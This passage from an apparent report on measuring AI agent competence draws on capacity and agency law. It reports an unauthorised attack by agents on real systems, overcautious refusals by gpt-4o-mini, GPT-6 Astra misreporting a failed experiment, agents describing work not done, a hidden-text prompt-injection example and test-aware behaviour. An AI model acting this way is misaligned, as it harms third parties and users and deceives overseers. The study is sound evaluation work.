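The model's stated belief may not have been genuine, however. Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic had initially reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, and now says it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

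The belief also had little effect on what the model did. Anthropic reran the episode from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that its target was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of them, about the same share as before. An agent that recognises a danger and carries on seems to have a problem with valuing as well as appreciating. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route.

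Assessors struggle to separate the same two abilities in people with anorexia. Anthropic's researchers had an advantage because they could rerun the model from the same moment with one fact changed, which is impossible with a patient.

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model should deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. The model could still read the reminder, so Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum outweighed it, rather than that the model forgot it. If this happens in ordinary tasks too, Ms Amari should have her budget repeated just before the agent pays, as well as at the start.

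Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target in its instructions. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The third model, an unreleased research model, tested whether its surroundings were real, misread the results, and stopped once it realised its mistake, although in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic calls the behaviour in all three cases misaligned. A breakdown into sub-abilities would also show that Claude Opus 4.7 mainly misjudged whether it had permission, while the other two mainly misjudged whether their surroundings were real. These problems probably need different remedies.

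### What the human list lacks

Ms Amari's agent could have every ability that survives from the human list and still serve her badly. Agency law suggests four additions.

The agent first has to stay within its permission. Capacity law has no equivalent, because an adult with capacity needs nobody's permission to spend their own money. Ms Amari's card might allow a payment of £900, but she has authorised only £300. The agent should not book a £340 flight, even if nothing cheaper would get her there in time. It can also interpret its permission too narrowly. Kolt notes that a human agent's authority extends to steps necessary or incidental to the task, so the AI agent should not need separate approval to enter her name on the airline's form.

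The agent should also ask when its instructions are unclear. The *Restatement* requires human agents to interpret instructions reasonably, and sometimes to seek clarification. But asking about everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) offers the useful rule that an agent should seek clarification whenever the uncertainty could change the outcome. Ms Amari did not say whether the £300 had to cover a suitcase, but the agent has no reason to ask if every suitable fare includes one.

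*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for actions that are irreversible, affect other people, involve significant money or have legal consequences. Developers would have to make the agent describe such an action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. Buying a non-refundable ticket would probably qualify. Users could knowingly relax this control, and the record would show that they had chosen to.

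Next, the agent has to report obstacles. Human agents must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the person they act for would want to know or that matter to the task. If the only flight under £300 lands at half past ten, the agent should tell Ms Amari before booking anything. Booking it and telling her only that the trip is back on would hide the fact that the agent had followed just half of her instruction. Kolt points out that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". Raters could avoid some of this difficulty by checking whether the arrival time was on a page the agent had opened.

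The last addition is loyalty, which means acting for the user's benefit. Human agents may not, for example, take secret profits, help the other side of a transaction, or use confidential information for their own ends. If a travel site pays the AI agent's provider a commission, the agent should not steer Ms Amari there. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The interests of the companies that build them are a more immediate concern. Desai and Riedl think loyalty and conflicts of interest are missing from current computer science, and want developers to include them when they train models to follow human values.

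Loyalty is not really an ability. An agent may be able to find the best flight and still choose the one that pays it a commission. Raters can observe disloyalty only when the user's interests conflict with someone else's, so a test without such conflicts cannot measure loyalty.

Kane and colleagues dropped vulnerability to influence from their typology for a legal reason that does not apply to agents. It may be worth restoring, because a web page can contain hidden instructions intended to hijack an agent. For example, a hotel's site might include hidden text instructing any visiting agent to book the most expensive room. Raters could record vulnerability to such instructions as a separate weakness or count it under loyalty, since an agent that follows them instead of its user's instructions is no longer acting for the user.

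### Existing lists of agent abilities

Several researchers have already divided an agent's competence or conduct into parts. The earliest of the four lists compared here is from *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which aims to have machines such as delivery robots assess their own chances of completing a task. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework to help organisations manage the risks of agents. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests whether a model keeps to duties written into a contract.

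| Work | Parts | Where the list came from | Test of agreement between human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelsen and colleagues | Five: expected outcome, quality of the problem-solving method, quality of the machine's model and data, fit with the user's intent, past experience | Engineering principles about uncertainty and safety margins | Not applicable, because the machine computes its own scores |
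| D'Oro and colleagues | Six: carrying out tasks, clarifying intent, tracking progress, personalisation, transparency, safety | The researchers' own six design principles | None apparent |
| Khoo and colleagues | Thirteen kinds of action or skill, such as planning, making payments and running code | The researchers' own classification | None apparent |
| Greenwood | Duties to act, be loyal, take care, obey and disclose, plus a duty to let users confirm transactions | A model contract and a US statute | None apparent |

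Unlike the court typology, none of these lists came from explanations that people gave in real disputes. AI agents have no equivalent of the Court of Protection, so there is no large collection of rulings to read. But a list that starts from principles or a contract can contain only the failures its designers thought of, whereas the typology's category for imagining came from the court judgments themselves. Incident reports like Anthropic's might eventually serve a similar purpose for agents.

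Israelsen and colleagues' method is a form of machine insight in which the machine uses statistics from its own planning to estimate how likely it is to meet a standard that a person has set. They worked out detailed calculations for two of the five factors, expected outcome and the quality of the problem-solving method. These calculations are designed for planners that use an explicit mathematical model of actions and uncertain results. A language-model agent does not readily provide the same statistics.

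Khoo and colleagues use "capability" to mean an action that a system can take by itself, not how well it judges when to take it. On their approach, a system with more capabilities needs stricter controls. Under capacity law, by contrast, people who show more ability keep more freedom. Both views make sense for Ms Amari's agent, because its access to her card makes it more dangerous, while good judgement about fares would make it safer to leave unsupervised. A user needs to know about both access and judgement, which could easily be confused in a single competence score.

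D'Oro and colleagues propose the list closest to the additions suggested here. Their list covers permissions, clarifying instructions and reporting progress, but loyalty is not one of its six capabilities. It also describes levels of performance for each capability. On one scale, an agent at the lowest level accepts only fixed settings, while one at the third level follows open-ended instructions in ordinary language.

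Greenwood's is the only one of the four that scores an agent's conduct against duties to its user. He gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a set of duties and a file of permissions, including a $200 limit per purchase and a list of approved sellers. The model answered 47 requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses. Seven rule-based programs checked the answers against specific duties, and a second language model compared each answer with the expected answer in Greenwood's dataset.

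In the April 2026 run, the model passed this final comparison in 33 of the 40 consumer cases and all 7 business cases. All seven consumer failures were unnecessary refusals. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it could only make purchases from certain sellers, and it refused to recommend a restaurant for much the same reason. It had applied a limit on spending to requests that involved no spending. Greenwood sees a conflict between the duty to act and the duty to obey, and advises developers to give agents examples of what they should do as well as warnings.

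The results are less solid than the percentages suggest. A model that passes seven cases out of seven could have a true pass rate as low as about 60%. The model passed the check on letting users confirm a transaction in all 47 cases, but refusals counted as passes because there was no transaction to confirm. The test also examined a model's written replies, not the actions of a working agent, so it could show that Ms Amari's agent asks for confirmation but not that it waits for her answer before paying.

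The expected answers are also open to dispute. In one case, the model was asked for a credit report on a man called John Doe, to give to a bank. It refused on privacy grounds and failed, because the expected answer was to produce the report with care. Greenwood admits that this refusal looks defensible, and two lawyers might well disagree about it. An independent rerun closely matched his scores, which shows that the automated method is repeatable, but not that human raters would agree with the verdicts.

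### Competence and performance

A list of sub-abilities is meant to describe competence, but raters see only performance on particular tasks. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much the two can differ. They adapted the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated knowing a language from using it on a given occasion. They count a model as competent at a type of problem only if it answers correctly at every problem size and in every equivalent wording.

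Each problem describes a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem has the statements in a shuffled order, with some worded the other way round, as in "Bob is behind Amy", but the correct answer is the same.

With four people, the model GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 97% of cases. With 1,024 people, it answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs with valid answers. In another 32.7% of those pairs, it got one right and the other wrong. Changing its answer this often shows that it was not applying the rule reliably.

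More reasoning helped a great deal. The newer GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, scored above 99% on both versions at sizes up to 1,024. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original version but only 65% on the equivalent one. The researchers also presented the problems differently in this test, so size alone may not explain the drop. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

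Even correct answers do not show that a model worked through the whole line, because the person at the front appears in only one statement and finding it is enough to answer the question. Jiang and Zhai therefore say that a finite test can reveal a lack of competence but never certify competence completely. Ms Amari's agent might likewise obey "spend no more than £300" in every trial and still overspend when she writes "I have £300 for this".

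Capacity assessors also generalise from a short interview, but they have better grounds to, because someone who can explain an operation's risks once can usually explain them again in different words. Israelsen and colleagues warn that our ability to judge other people's competence does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in unfamiliar ways.

In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the model had a relevant ability but did not use it during the task. Copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence separately could usually recognise a real system, so a test of that ability alone would have given a reassuring result. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult who can weigh a risk still has capacity even if they don't bother to. But an agent should get no credit for an ability it fails to use, because its user bears the consequences either way.

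## How ratings of an AI agent could be made and checked

Ms Amari depends on what her agent does, so raters should judge complete records of its work. A record is the log of one attempt at a task, including the instructions, the pages the agent opened, its actions and everything it wrote. The study proposed here would test whether people agree about such records. It would also compare raters who score each sub-ability with raters who give only an overall verdict, a comparison that the research on doctors lacks.

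### A proposed reliability study

The numbers are only illustrative, but the order of the steps matters:

1. Run an agent five times on each of 64 everyday tasks, such as rebooking a flight, which gives 320 records. Choose tasks that the agent sometimes fails. Set aside 20 records for training, 100 for a first round and 200 for a final round, keeping all five runs of a task together.
2. Write a definition of each sub-ability, with examples of a pass, a failure and a borderline case.
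3. Recruit raters who did not write the definitions, and let them practise on the 20 training records and discuss their ratings.
4. Have them rate the 100 first-round records without seeing each other's answers. They score every sub-ability, then say whether the agent showed the competence that the task required.
5. Calculate kappa for each sub-ability and for the verdict, and publish the counts behind it. Go through the disagreements with the raters and rewrite the definitions that caused them.
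6. Retest on the 200 fresh records with 40 new raters. Randomly assign half of them to score the sub-abilities before giving a verdict, and the other half to give only a verdict.

If five people from each group judged each final-round record, each person would rate 50 records.

As in the comparison suggested for doctors, both groups should read the same definitions. A third group that hasn't read them could show how much the definitions alone help. The groups should also spend about the same time on each record. Otherwise, scoring the parts might improve agreement only because it makes raters slow down.

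Raters also need to be able to answer "no opportunity", for example when a record contains no conflict of interest that would test loyalty. Counting such a record as a pass would make the agent look better than the evidence justifies.

Kappa is imprecise even with 200 records. If two raters judged all of them, failed half and reached a kappa of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.80. With 50 records, it would run from about 0.50 to 0.90, too wide to detect most plausible differences between the groups. The true uncertainty would be greater because five runs of the same task tend to be alike.

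### A reliable verdict with an unreliable part

Suppose two raters judge 100 records on remembering and appreciating, and fail the agent overall if it fails either one. These invented results show how they could agree about the verdict but not about the reason for it:

| | Remembering | Appreciating | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters find a failure | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| Only the first rater does | 0 | 10 | 3 |
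| Only the second rater does | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither does | 74 | 79 | 66 |
| Percentage agreement | 97% | 84% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

At least one of the two raters found a failure of appreciation in 21 records, but both found one in only 5 of these. In 13 of the 16 disputed records, both raters had already failed the agent for forgetting something, so the dispute did not change the verdict.

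A developer trying to fix the agent would work on 15 failures of appreciation if they trusted the first rater, and on 11, most of them different, if they trusted the second. The researchers should therefore report the verdict and the ratings for remembering, but withhold the ratings for appreciating until they have a better definition of it.

The new definition might count a failure of appreciation only if the agent stated a relevant fact and then acted against it, as when it bought a non-refundable fare to "hold" a seat. This would exclude some real failures, but two people could check each case against the same lines of the log.

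### Agreement between raters and consistency in the agent

Raters can agree perfectly about an erratic agent. Suppose Ms Amari's agent gets her to Lisbon in time for her meeting in three runs out of five. If both raters judge every run correctly, their kappa is 1, but she has a 40% chance of missing the meeting.

Running each task five times lets researchers separate problems with the ratings from inconsistency in the agent. If two people disagree about the same run, the cause is the raters or the definitions. If one person passes some runs of a task and fails others, the cause is mostly the agent, but raters can also change their minds, so researchers should have them judge some records twice to see how often this happens.

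*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of consistency. The researchers borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

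| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, actions and resources used | Whether an agent succeeded often varied from run to run. Agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders |
| Robustness | Compared accuracy before and after tool failures, format changes and rewording of the instructions | Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes, but many were sensitive to rewording |
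| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task, and compared this with their success | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and judge how serious each case was | Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund |

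To measure consistency of outcome, they calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average the results. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. This equals the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa for raters, applied to pairs of runs. With an 80% success rate, two independent runs match 68% of the time, so the kappa is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36.

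An agent that fails a task every time also scores 1 for consistency, so consistency alone doesn't measure competence. But it can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose one agent always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while another succeeds in four runs out of five on every task. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. Ms Amari could learn which two tasks not to give the first agent, but she would have to check everything the second one did.

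Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score but report safety separately. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that did the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99, and averaging that with the other scores would hide the danger.

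Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do the same task. The researchers used only one software set-up for each set of tasks, and another might have given different results.

The models they tested came out before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, but newer agents are still inconsistent. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a November 2026 test that ran each personal task three times under identical conditions. Even the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

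These four dimensions and the sub-abilities measure different things. Repeated runs can show that an agent pays the right amount only four times in five, but not whether it failed because it forgot the limit or misread the price. Raters could find out by scoring the sub-abilities in the failed runs. The two approaches overlap most on predictability, which resembles an agent's insight into its own limits.

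### Why averages mislead

An average can also hide whether an agent does any task well enough. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. A November round included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

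Suppose there are 20 tasks, each with 20 requirements. An agent that meets 13 requirements on every task averages 65% but completes no task to standard. Another agent could also average 65% by meeting every requirement on 13 tasks and none on the other seven, and its user could delegate those 13 tasks to it right away.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round covered 11 tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget (a limit on how much text a model can process) that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. It might have met many of the task's easier requirements, but the mistake made its main conclusion worthless.

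No model met the standard, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once agents can do them will always make agents look unready, so its results are better evidence about the remaining tasks than about the whole job.

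Average scores also depend on the mix of tasks. In ShellBench, agents failed to take account of a child who needed collecting from school in 79.5% of cases, but failed to spot and hide a confidential token in 18.6% of attempts at another task. About 10% of attempts with the right result still broke a safety requirement. A study of agents should therefore report results for each kind of task and count a correct result that broke a rule as a failure.

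### Language models as raters

Reading hundreds of agent logs would take people a long time, so researchers will be tempted to use language models as raters. Studies in medicine and law show some of the likely problems, though they tested models on interviews and descriptions of people, not agent logs.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on written summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. For each person, the models chose one of four legal grounds for appointing a guardian or legal adviser, or recommended no guardianship. Their agreement with the recommendations of a board of three medical specialists, measured by kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.73. The best model matched the board in 86% of cases, but always recommending full guardianship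 for mental disorder would have matched it in 66%.

When the researchers repeated the test about a month later, each model agreed with its own earlier answers with a kappa of 0.87 to 0.95. But the models identified only about 30% of the 27 cases in which the board had recommended guardianship because of old age, disability or serious illness. They usually chose a more restrictive measure, full guardianship for mental disorder. Under Turkish law, the ground they missed depends on the person's own request, and the summaries omitted whether the person had made one. Repeating the test could not reveal that the models lacked this decisive fact. Researchers who shorten agent logs for a model rater could easily cut a decisive fact too, such as the message in which Ms Amari raised her limit.

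Rating separate items is closer to what the proposed study needs. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, on rating 100 psychiatric symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. The models read transcripts of three interviews with an actor, while the clinicians watched the videos. Three experts agreed on the reference answers.

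The two best models matched the experts on 72% of items and the average clinician matched the experts on 68%, but their mistakes differed. The clinicians tended to rate symptoms that the interview gave no basis for judging, which accounted for 44 of the 69 items on which their most common answer was wrong. GPT-5.1 tended to answer "not assessable" when the experts considered the symptom absent. Raters of agents may have the same trouble with "no opportunity", so the practice records should include several examples of it.

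*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) compares psychiatrists' scores with those of three older models, which rated 39 items from 0 to 3 using transcripts of interviews with 101 cancer patients. The models' intraclass correlations with the psychiatrists were 0.82 to 0.87, compared with 0.91 between two psychiatrists in a sample of 30 cases. The models' clear errors about whether a symptom was clinically significant came most often from misapplying the severity threshold. Two of the three models also found more significant symptoms per patient than the psychiatrists did. Differences in strictness were a major source of disagreement among doctors too, and model raters will need equally clear rules about how bad a failure has to be.

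Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave three models and five physicians 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, including some about capacity and refusing treatment. The models agreed with one another almost as well as the physicians did (kappas of 0.73 versus 0.77), but each model's kappa with the physicians' majority answer was between 0 and 0.32. A panel of only models could therefore look reliable even if all the models made the same mistakes.

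The researchers then rewrote the prompts until they could not reduce the differences further, and the kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. But they tested the new prompts on the same 44 cases. In one case, a nine-year-old with a broken elbow needed surgery that was not urgent, and the original question was whether the surgeon could go ahead. The revised question was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which pointed the model towards the answer. The improvement might be much smaller on new cases, so the proposed study retests its definitions on fresh records.

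Any target for model raters should account for how often people agree. Pairs of clinicians in the study by Lenz and colleagues gave the same rating only 65% of the time. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports a similar figure, 71%, for human experts on tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined. A model that agrees with one expert 70% of the time may be doing as well as a second expert.

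Model raters show promise for settling disagreements between human raters. Lenz and colleagues simulated this with pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of items. Compared with picking one of the two clinicians at random, using GPT-5.1 as the tiebreaker raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for the depression interview and 11 for the schizophrenia interview. Using a board-certified clinician as the tiebreaker raised it by 21 and 18 points, respectively. For agent logs, a model could rate every record while people independently rated a random sample and anything the model flagged. The people should not see the model's rating first, because they may follow it.

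### Whether a detailed rubric helps a model judge

A rubric lists the items a rater should score, often with a definition for each. Detailed instructions do not always help a model agree with people, although scoring items separately might be expected to work better than giving a single score. When Lenz and colleagues added the official definition of each symptom to the prompt, the ten models' average accuracy fell slightly, from 63% to 61%. The two best models improved from 70% to 72%, while another fell from 66% to 53%. Long definitions may distract weaker models even if they help strong ones.

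In a pilot, the Korean researchers tried two kinds of rubric. One described each score separately for every symptom, while the other used a single scale of frequency, duration and effect on daily life for all symptoms. They chose the single scale because the models seemed to apply it more consistently, though they give no figures from the pilot. This suggests rating agents on a single scale of how serious a failure is across all the sub-abilities, with a short definition of each sub-ability.

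Raters can also agree much more on some items than on others. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on a Carnegie Mellon experiment in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and GPT-6 Astra judged the results. Human scientists agreed with its judgements of the direction of the research in every case, but with its judgements of scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems, and it came first. It may have deserved to, but the judge should not be one of the systems being rated.

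None of these studies compares an itemised rubric with a single score on the same material. The proposed study could do so with little extra work by having the same model rate the 200 final-round records both ways and comparing each set of verdicts with the human raters' majority view. To be fair to both methods, that majority view should be drawn from equal numbers of raters from the two groups.

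### Two threats to validity

Raters could agree perfectly and still all be misled by the record they are rating. The first danger is that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that this can happen even when the conclusion is correct.

Raters should therefore base their scores mainly on actions, and check the agent's account against the log. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, most of the papers that failed the judge's check for scientific integrity described work that the systems had not done. The proposed study could also hide the written reasoning from some raters. If an agent scored much higher when raters could see its reasoning, its explanations would probably be more persuasive than its conduct.

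The second danger is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that use agents, advises testers to account for possible deceptive behaviour during evaluation. With users' consent, researchers could compare records of ordinary use with test runs of similar tasks. A higher failure rate in ordinary use would be a warning sign, although it might only mean that real tasks are messier.

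### From ratings to permission

Since competence is specific to a task, a user can let an agent search for flights but not buy them, and extend its permissions as the evidence of its competence improves.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three levels, the user is first a collaborator, who shares the work; then a consultant, who gives advice and preferences; and then an approver, who deals only with obstacles and important actions. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off but not redirect it.

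The researchers propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would submit the agent with evidence about how it involves its user, and the body would run its own tests. Ms Amari would learn from a certificate that her agent asks for approval before important actions, but not whether its judgement is good, because the researchers treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability.

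Their proposed test of autonomy comes closer to measuring competence. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The result is the least help the agent needs. But if the rate is an average across all tasks, an agent could pass while failing every task of one important kind.

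The World Economic Forum's guide divides permission more finely. For each use of an agent, an organisation writes an authorization profile that lists permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, who approves the conditional ones, and what evidence would justify giving the agent more authority. The evidence has to include repeatable performance across runs. A profile for Ms Amari's agent might look like this:

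| Action | Permission at first | Evidence needed to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Search and compare fares | Permitted | None |
| Buy a refundable ticket for up to £300 | Conditional on her approval | Reliable ratings showing that it remembers limits and checks dates, in repeated runs |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket for up to £300 | Conditional on her approval | The same, plus reliable ratings for appreciation |
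| Claim a refund on her original booking | Conditional on her approval | Reliable ratings showing that it foresees side effects, such as losing her return flight |
| Spend more than £300 | Prohibited | None, because only she can raise the limit |

Given the ratings in the invented example, she could consider relaxing the second row but not the third. The raters agreed about remembering, so she could rely on the agent's results on remembering and checking dates if they were good enough. The raters disagreed so much about appreciation that even excellent ratings from one of them would not justify letting the agent buy tickets it cannot return.

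It takes many successful trials to show that an agent rarely makes mistakes. An agent that made no mistakes in 60 independent trial purchases could still have a true error rate of almost 5%. Reducing that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 flawless trials. That many may be reasonable for a company that makes thousands of bookings, but no individual user could run them, so developers or certifiers would have to.

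Technical limits can replace some of this evidence. If Ms Amari gives the agent a payment card with a £300 limit, she no longer has to trust it to remember the limit. The World Economic Forum's guide recommends building such controls into the system where the agent cannot bypass them. They work well for amounts and access, but a card limit cannot prevent the agent from booking a flight that lands after the meeting has started.

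Her approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people who approve many actions may stop reading them. The guide suggests saving human review for consequential actions and occasionally testing reviewers with cases whose correct answer is known. These tests could use records that raters in the reliability study agreed on.

Permissions also have to expire because, as Pan, Hong and Xie note, evidence about one version of a system may no longer hold after a change to its model, prompts or tools. Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew a certificate after such changes, with a faster process for minor ones. Someone would then have to rate the agent again, perhaps several times a year. A model rater could do most of the rating if it had already matched human raters on fresh records, but people would still need to check a sample each time, since an update might introduce a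 kind of failure that the model rater had never encountered.
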